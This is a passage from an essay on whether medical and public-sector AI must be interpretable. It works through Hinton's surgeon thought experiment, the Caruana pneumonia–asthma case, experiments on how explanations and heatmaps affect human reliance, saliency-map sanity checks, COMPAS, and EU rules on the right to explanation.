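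Even if we accept the choice, it matters where the two cure rates come from. The human surgeon may get the most difficult patients, as the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo points out in a footnote to *The AI/ML Wars* (2022). Suppose the two surgeons are equally good, and each cures 95% of patients with easy tumours and 75% of patients with hard ones. If three quarters of the AI's patients have easy tumours but only a quarter of the human's do, their cure rates are

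$$0.75 \times 95\% + 0.25 \times 75\% = 90\%$$

$$0.25 \times 95\% + 0.75 \times 75\% = 80\%$$

These are exactly Hinton's figures, and the AI has no advantage. A trial that randomly assigned patients to surgeons would remove this problem.

It wouldn't remove the problem of patients unlike those in the trial. Suppose the AI cures 90% of familiar patients but only 50% of unfamiliar ones, while the human cures 80% of both. If a share $s$ of all patients are unfamiliar, the AI's overall cure rate is

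$$0.9(1-s) + 0.5s = 0.9 - 0.4s$$

This equals 80% when $s = 0.25$, so the AI's advantage disappears once a quarter of patients are unfamiliar. When a tenth are unfamiliar, the AI still does better overall, at 86%, but the unfamiliar patients would have had a much better chance with the human.

The best policy is to send each group to the surgeon who treats it better. If a quarter of patients are unfamiliar, this cures 87.5% of all patients, compared with 80% for either surgeon alone. But it requires someone to know which patients are unfamiliar.

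A trial can reveal the patients for whom an AI works poorly if it includes enough of them and someone has recorded what sets them apart. Among 1,000 trial patients, 50 might have had their scans on an unusual machine. If the AI cured about 25 of them instead of the expected 45, chance could hardly explain the gap. But if nobody recorded the type of machine, the trial would show only an overall cure rate of 88%. A correct explanation that revealed the AI's dependence on the machine could warn the hospital, if somebody understood what it implied. The two sides of the debate disagree about whether trials or explanations will find more of these patients.

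### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made the fullest case for relying on trials. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) recounts his point that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century without being sure why it works. Choosing a less accurate model puts patients at risk, and unless other benefits clearly make up for this, London wrote, "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice".

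Medical history also supports him, because treatments based on good explanations have sometimes killed patients. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats because they reasonably believed that irregular beats led to sudden death. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The drugs did suppress irregular beats, and only the trial revealed the extra deaths.

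Some medical researchers want regulators to treat AI in the same way. Mayo quotes Babic and colleagues, who urged regulators in 2021 to rely more on well-designed clinical trials, at least for riskier devices, and less on whether anyone can explain the system. Some doctors think similarly. In *Building a house without foundations*, an interview study of intensive-care staff in 24 countries, one doctor said he would be comfortable using a system he couldn't explain if there was evidence that it worked. Another noted that anaesthetists already rely on monitors that give them a number, without knowing how the patented algorithm calculates it.

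But the comparison with drugs works only if AI systems get comparable trials, and David Naylor, a physician who worked with Hinton to promote AI in medicine, doubts that they should. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, he lists the belief that "we need randomized trials for everything" among the forces that could slow adoption. He argues that most of these systems are diagnostic tests or predictive scores, so they need careful validation but can't reasonably undergo the same kind of trial. If he is right, hospitals will have to rely on weaker evidence than they have for aspirin, which makes knowing how a system works more valuable.

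Aspirin also has much the same effect in every hospital, whereas a network may depend on one hospital's scanners or habits, as the X-ray network that recognised a metal token did. The drug stays the same after its trial, but a developer may update a network, and the trial's results may not apply to the updated version.

Hatherley and colleagues object that an accurate system helps patients only if doctors act on its warnings. Suppose an opaque system detects 90% of tumours but doctors follow up only 60% of its correct warnings, while a readable one detects 85% and doctors follow up 80%. Doctors using the opaque system then treat 54% of tumours, and those using the readable one treat 68%. This is a sound argument against judging a system by its accuracy alone, but it assumes that explanations lead doctors to follow up correct warnings and not just warnings in general.

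### Asthma patients who looked safe

In the debate, Caruana gave an example from his own work. In the mid-1990s, he trained neural networks to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Given a patient who died and one who survived, the networks ranked the patient who died as riskier 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression.

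Another team member had trained a rule-learning program on the same records, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. In fact, asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Nautilus explains that the hospital's policy was to send these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they rarely developed severe complications. Caruana and colleagues reasoned that the neural networks had surely learned the same pattern, but nobody could see it in them. The team decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead.

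More testing on the hospital's records could not have revealed the fault. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die when they receive intensive care and 15% would die at home. All the asthma patients in the records received intensive care, so a model that predicts a 5% risk of death for them is accurate on those records, including any held back for testing. If the hospital sent such patients home because of that prediction, their risk would triple.

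Reading the rule exposed the mistake without harming anyone, whereas a randomised trial would have had to send some asthma patients home and count the deaths. The case for interpretability is strongest when, as here, the alternative test is dangerous.

LeCun's side could fairly reply that a careful tester could have found the problem without reading the network, by changing "asthma" from no to yes in a patient's record and watching the predicted risk fall. But she would have had to think of testing asthma, whereas the team noticed it because of the rule. Someone also had to know that the rule was medically absurd. If the rule had been about an obscure blood test, the team might have accepted it or even published it as a discovery.

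The logistic regression the team chose out of caution was much less accurate than the networks. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues reduced this loss of accuracy with an additive model. It was at least as accurate as a random forest on pneumonia data, and a doctor could see the asthma effect and remove it. The model also associated a history of chest pain with lower risk, possibly because those patients get care sooner.

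### Whether people can explain themselves

Hinton thinks critics hold machines to a standard of explanation that people can't meet either. In the University of Toronto article, he scrawls a "2" and asks what makes it a two. People can list some characteristics if pressed, but he can always draw a two that has none of them. He says radiologists also recognise things in scans without knowing exactly how.

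In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues ask whether this is a double standard. They observe that people are often wrong about their real motives and hide this, even from themselves, by inventing reasons afterwards. In a 2005 Swedish experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the swap and readily gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

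A common reply is that a patient can at least question a doctor. *Beyond the Black Box*, a review of AI in neurosurgery, describes a surgeon who advises against operating on an aneurysm and cites the patient's age, the aneurysm's shape and location, and the results of similar operations. The family can challenge any of these reasons. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* accepts that the brain is itself a black box but argues that being able to have such a conversation makes a difference.

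This reply holds even if the surgeon is wrong about how she reached her decision. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes how someone reached a judgement, from a justification, which gives reasons to think the judgement is good. The surgeon may have decided on a hunch, but if she says that 12% of patients like this one die in the operation, another surgeon can still check that figure.

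But a language model can offer reasons of this kind too, and a person can check them in the same way. If a justification is enough for a surgeon, it is hard to see why we should also need to understand a machine's inner workings. Machines do pose one extra risk, because a thousand hospitals may use the same network and all make the same mistake, whereas a thousand doctors will make different ones. That gives developers a reason to examine a widely used network more closely than they would examine any one doctor.

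### Experiments on people who see explanations

Much of the argument depends on whether an explanation helps people notice a system's mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments using a model that added up weighted features such as floor area and the number of bathrooms. The model used either two or eight features. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the predictions.

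People who saw the weights of a two-feature model were better at working out what it would predict, so the model was easier to understand. But they did not follow its advice more closely. They were also worse at correcting its large errors, such as overpricing a small apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted them. When the experimenters pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the difference disappeared.

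Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of product reviews and answer questions from the American law school entrance test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice helped, but adding explanations didn't improve the results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, which is useful only if the AI is more accurate than the person.

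People react similarly to explanations from language models. In a 2025 experiment with 308 participants, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, both of which give the reader something to check.

In the experiment closest to the surgeon case, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 doctors and other clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. In some cases, the clinicians saw predictions from an AI model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

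| AI model | Change without heatmap | Change with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps could have revealed that the biased model relied on the wrong parts of the image, but showing them recovered only about two of the eleven lost points, a difference that chance could explain. This is strong evidence against relying on busy clinicians to catch a model's mistakes from a heatmap, but weaker evidence against the kind of review that found the asthma rule, where a team had time to study the whole model before anyone used it.

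Explanations have helped in some settings. In a 2024 study by Julian Senoner and colleagues, factory workers inspecting electronic products and radiologists reading chest X-rays did better with heatmaps than with the AI's score alone. A factory worker can quickly check the explanation by looking for a defect at the highlighted spot.

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Surgery* (2020) describes a system that warns anaesthetists when a patient's blood oxygen is likely to fall and lists the factors behind the warning. Its developers estimated that it could help anaesthetists anticipate 30% of such events instead of 15%. But the estimate covers the warnings and the listed factors together, so the warnings alone might have helped as much.

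### Heatmaps that ignore the network

An explanation can also be wrong about the network. A simple heatmap shows how much each pixel $x_i$ affects the score $S$ that the network gives to its answer:

$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

If changing a pixel slightly would change the score a lot, the pixel appears bright. Researchers have invented many variations that produce cleaner pictures.

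Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested several of them in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. This destroyed what the network had learned, so a heatmap that depended on that learning should have changed completely. Heatmaps from plain gradients, as in the formula above, did change, and so did those from a popular method called Grad-CAM. But guided backpropagation produced nearly the same heatmaps after they had randomised the higher layers. These looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using the network.

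A doctor who saw one of these pictures couldn't tell whether it showed what the network had relied on, because the outline of a tumour looks like a convincing explanation for a cancer diagnosis either way. In Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton complains of people "throwing spaghetti at the wall and calling it explanations". His complaint applies to methods that nobody has checked. Adebayo and colleagues' test is easy to run, and hospitals shouldn't use a method that fails it.

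Passing the test isn't enough if a patient is unlike anyone in the model's training data. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece et al., 2020) illustrates this with an imaginary military analyst whose network identifies enemy vehicles. If an explanation shows that the network is relying on a camouflage pattern, and she knows that different vehicles share that pattern, she can disregard its answer. But if the enemy introduces a new pattern, the explanation may be meaningless. An estimate of how much the image differs from the network's training data would then help her more.

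In the surgeon case, the hospital could use such a warning to decide which patients to send to the human surgeon, without an explanation of how the AI works. The warning also resembles what helped people with the unusual apartments. However, Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that reliable estimates of this kind are hard to produce. Measuring distance from the training data also wouldn't have caught the asthma mistake, because the records contained plenty of asthma patients.

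### Reasons that a person can contest

Someone who has lost parole or home care needs to know whether the decision in their own case was right, and a system's average accuracy can't tell them. A parole board turned down Glenn Rodriguez because of a miscalculated COMPAS score, according to Rudin, in *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models*. COMPAS relies on 137 answers that staff enter by hand. If they get 1% of them wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in a person's file is

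$$1 - 0.99^{137} \approx 75\%$$

Rodriguez could find a wrong answer by checking a list of what staff had entered. He would also need the formula, which the company kept secret, to show that the error had changed his score.

*The Black Box Has Dark Corners* describes how automated systems in Arkansas and Idaho cut healthcare benefits for thousands of people, who typically couldn't find out why or how to appeal. A legal-aid lawyer's court challenge revealed that the Arkansas software had mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy. Disclosure would have helped a lot with that system and with COMPAS, because neither was a neural network that nobody could follow. But a person affected by a decision from a network like FaceNet would learn almost nothing from seeing every weight.

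Sometimes people are arguing about the reason for a decision. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* explains that families often dispute a hospital's decision to withdraw treatment because they can't tell whether the doctors think the treatment is hopeless or are rationing it. Families can't learn which it is from a network that predicts death more accurately. The doctors can tell them without interpreting the network, though, because the doctors decide what to do with its prediction.

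Members of the public seem to draw a similar distinction. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which citizens' juries were less inclined to value interpretability over accuracy in healthcare than in other settings. This makes sense because a patient and a hospital both want the right diagnosis, while a job applicant may reasonably suspect that an employer has other aims.

The European Union's AI Act gives people a limited right to an explanation of decisions made using AI in certain high-risk areas, including hiring, credit and public benefits. Someone who believes such a decision has seriously harmed their health, safety or basic rights can ask for a clear and meaningful account of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right excludes software that counts as high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product such as a medical device, so many patients whose scans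 are read by AI won't have it. The Act also requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output, but it doesn't require anyone to identify what a network's internal parts represent.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that a new law has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

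An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of some automated decisions. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract because of an automated credit check. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in her case that a company has to explain intelligibly how it used a person's data, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough.
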